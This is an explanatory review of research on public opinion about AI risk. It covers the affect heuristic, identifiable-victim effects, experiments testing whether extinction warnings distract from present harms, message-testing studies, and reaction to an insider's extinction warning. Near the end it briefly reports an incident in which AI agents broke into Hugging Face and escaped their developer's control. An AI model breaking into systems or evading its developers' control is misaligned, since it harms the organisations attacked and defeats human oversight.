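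About two-thirds of Americans told Ipsos in October that they opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, so local costs don't fully explain the opposition. Even more opposed building them in their own communities. Since 57 per cent called AI bad for society, at least roughly one American in ten opposed new data centres without holding that view. Developers need computing power to train more capable models, so if enough towns reject data centres, worries about electricity bills could slow AI development more than fear of extinction has.

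## What changes people's minds: psychology and experiments

Experiments can show what changes people's opinions of AI more easily than polls can, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. Psychologists began studying how people weigh risks against benefits long before chatbots existed, mostly for hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides.

### Why useful things seem safe

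In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues reported that the more benefit people saw in a technology or activity, the less risk they tended to see in it. Later studies found the same. People typically rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as the opposite.

This is odd, because more dangerous things are probably more useful on average. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that governments tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. The dangerous things that remain legal should therefore mostly be useful.

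In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity judged its risks to be low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. With two colleagues, they later proposed that people judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling that the activity is good or bad, instead of working out each separately. They called this the "affect heuristic", affect being the psychologists' word for such a feeling.

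Finucane and colleagues had 54 students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and gave about half the students roughly five seconds for each rating. Risk and benefit ratings were more strongly opposed among the hurried students, with an average correlation of −0.37, compared with −0.12 for the others, where −1 would mean perfectly opposed ratings and 0 unrelated ones. If this pattern came from carefully weighing the pros and cons and then giving an overall verdict in answer to both questions, time pressure should have weakened it. The sample was small, though, and a different analysis of the same ratings gave a narrower gap of borderline significance.

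In their other, more direct experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text mentioned no benefits.

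Information about benefits had a similar effect on judgments of risk. After reading that nuclear power could supply almost unlimited electricity without imported oil, students rated it as less risky, although they had learned nothing about its safety.

Many students did not react this way. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 per cent and stayed the same in 31 per cent.

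Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), using the same texts with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same effect, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was riskier. If people judge AI the same way, an impressive assistant may reassure them, but a disappointing one may not frighten them.

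Efendic and colleagues also warn that neither experiment proves that feelings are the cause. A student might instead reason that a country would not rely on nuclear power for so much of its electricity unless engineers had made it safe. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* adds to this doubt by reporting that the usual pattern appeared among people who enjoy demanding thought, while those who do not enjoy it tended to think riskier technologies more beneficial. A shortcut that saves people from thinking should have produced the opposite result. The pattern is well supported, though its cause is less certain. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* found it whether people rated risk and benefit together or separately.

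### Whether liking an assistant makes AI seem safe

If people apply the affect heuristic to AI, someone who likes ChatGPT will tend to see little danger in any AI, including future systems very different from ChatGPT. An illustrator angry that companies trained AI on her drawings will tend to find extinction more plausible, although her grievance has no bearing on it. The heuristic could therefore mislead people on both sides, though either side might still be right about the danger.

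Some studies of AI fit this prediction. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. The belief that AI in general is beneficial predicted support best, ahead of hawkish views on foreign policy. Few people have any experience of military AI, so many may be extending an opinion they formed by using chatbots. But people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use, which the heuristic does not predict. Some may have thought that if AI is dangerous, their own country's army should have it.

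*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a German survey of a representative sample about 71 tasks that AI might do. Respondents saw high risk and little benefit to society in letting AI decide legal cases. This pairing of high risk with little benefit is a familiar pattern, but it may also be a sensible opinion of that task.

Other findings suggest that people have mixed feelings about AI. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a survey in which 77 per cent of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent felt worried about their risks, so at least 47 per cent must have felt both.

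*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It studies AI that helps people make decisions, and separates confidence in the system's competence from warmth towards it. People who were more confident in the system saw less risk in it, but after controlling for confidence, people who felt warmer towards it saw slightly more. If the same is true of AI assistants, good answers reassure users but a friendly manner doesn't. Their view of the risk would then depend more on the assistant's record than on how much they like it.

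Using AI also seems to affect people's view of its benefits more than their view of its risks. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who had used chatbots expected more benefit from them for health questions than people who had not. How risky people thought chatbots were varied instead with education, politics and how keen they were to question hospital specialists.

One reason may be that users see an assistant's answers but not how a company built it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans scenarios involving an imaginary chatbot. Most participants knew about faults that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. A person can therefore become skilled at using an assistant without learning anything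 about the risks that arise inside the company that builds it.

### One death and millions of small gains

If an assistant saved each of 1.2 billion users ten minutes a year, it would save 200 million hours in total, or about 285 lifetimes of 80 years. Few users would notice the ten minutes, but a single death after long conversations with a chatbot can stay in the news for weeks.

Psychologists have long suspected that people care more about one identified victim than about many anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much to charity as those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people, they found no such effect. A name and a story may therefore matter less than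 many campaigners assume.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) offers two other explanations for the strong reaction to suicides linked to chatbots. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). They also pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, and most parents can imagine losing a child. The paper reports that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death. The timing supports these explanations, but search figures cannot show what people were thinking, or whether a report of the same harm that didn't name the victim would have had less effect.

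Giving one death more weight than many small gains can be reasonable. To compare saved minutes with lifetimes, we have to assume that enough minutes can make up for a death, and many people reject that. A death can also be someone's fault, and people reasonably want to know whether a company could have prevented it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

The distraction hypothesis holds that warnings of extinction draw people's attention away from present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that talk of an all-powerful technology encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that such talk lets a small group of technology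 executives dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that a company can look responsible by worrying about a future disaster while it neglects the harm its products do now.

Others worry that fears of extinction take up politicians' time or draw attention away from some people's suffering. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse images, although it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports that warning, also objects to treating extinction as the most important risk. It argues that rich countries' fears about the future can obscure harm to people in poorer ones, citing online misinformation campaigns in Kenya as an example.

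#### The headline experiments

If the hypothesis is right about individuals, reading about extinction should make them less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through the survey website Prolific. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

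The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, on one of three topics: catastrophe, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

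The table compares people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests, some of which would look significant by luck.

| What people rated | Experiment (2024) | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
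| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing one. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The seventh fell by 0.42 in May, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. That fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one of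 each kind. The June result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

In the June experiment, people in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took the question literally, since nothing could have a greater impact than extinction. Some may have let their doubts about whether extinction would happen affect their rating of how bad it would be.

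If people judge AI by one overall feeling, as the affect heuristic suggests, headlines about its benefits should reduce their fear of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi plot the ratings of people who read such headlines, but they focus on distraction and don't estimate how much the headlines changed readers' fears. That estimate would be more informative about the argument from usefulness than any of the results for the other headlines.

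#### Newspapers, budgets and parliaments

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction hypothesis, in which worrying about one risk makes a person worry less about another. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Hoes concludes cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

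The experiments also do not test the claims about institutions, which most supporters of the hypothesis care about more. A person can give two dangers the same high rating, but an editor with limited space or a committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

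Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms and found little sign of it. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws against AI-generated fakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's order on AI had covered bias, fraud and job losses, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but these facts are easy to check. They show that governments did not ignore present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

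Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks campaigners on safety and ethics have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, despite their reluctance to cooperate. Some choices still involve a trade-off. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction, so a laboratory with a fixed budget might have to choose between that and research on loss of control.

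### Which warnings move people to act

People can believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call every message important.

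Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and were worst or second-worst in most groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of the six themes.

The mental health results show the risk of relying on vivid stories. The message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often. With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen sentence can greatly affect the ranking, and this may be true of extinction too.

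Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction messages failed because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not compare them. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI. All four take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want those messages to fail, although their paper also argues on other grounds that they would.

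Warnings of extinction ranked last but may still have an effect, because one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. The ranking also does not show that a message about jobs would lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Counting petitions signed or letters sent would have been a better measure, but the researchers did not do this.

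#### An hour with the argument

A headline or a single sentence gives people little chance to consider the case for extinction risk. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience that heard the case discussed for about an hour. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience then asked questions.

Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and most respondents did not change their answer. The effect depended on how much they already knew.

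| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, or because they had fewer objections ready. Experts had presumably heard most of the arguments before. But the expert group had only ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates, so it is weak evidence that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

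The audience was self-selected, and 93 per cent of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the event's effect. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted until the following week. The study shows that a sustained argument can change willing listeners' answers, but it gives no reason to expect the same result from a random sample of Americans.

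### What the reaction of September 2026 adds

Less than a year after extinction came last in the message test, Jacob Coxon's posts about extinction reached a huge audience. Many people who saw them may have thought Coxon was wrong, so their reach doesn't necessarily contradict Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Polls later that month found little change in how much harm Americans expected from AI in their daily lives. In November, the people who voted against data centres mostly cited costs and pollution, the kind of concrete, local concerns we would expect from the message test.

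The warning was probably also more persuasive coming from Coxon, an insider who had just resigned, than as a line of text in the online survey.

OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face less than two months earlier. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to take extinction by AI seriously because nothing in their experience resembles it. By contrast, they argue, the television film *The Day After* could change opinion about nuclear war in 1983 because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a real case of AI agents escaping their developer's control should have made Coxon's warning easier to imagine, even though nobody was hurt. The reaction therefore fits their explanation, but it suggests that they were too quick to assume that the theme of extinction would always be weak.

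Much of the reaction also came from senators, executives and AI workers, a group too small to affect a survey of 1,063 ordinary Americans. They can put a subject on the political agenda even if most voters don't rank it highly. A message that fails to persuade the public may still persuade policymakers.

The resignation, the break-in and an approaching election came close together, so nobody can tell from this one case how much each contributed. Researchers could separate some of these effects by randomly assigning people to read the same warning from a campaigner, a serving executive or an employee who had just resigned, and having half of each group read about the break-in first. If extinction still came last in every group, neither the messenger nor the incident would be a good explanation for the response to Coxon.
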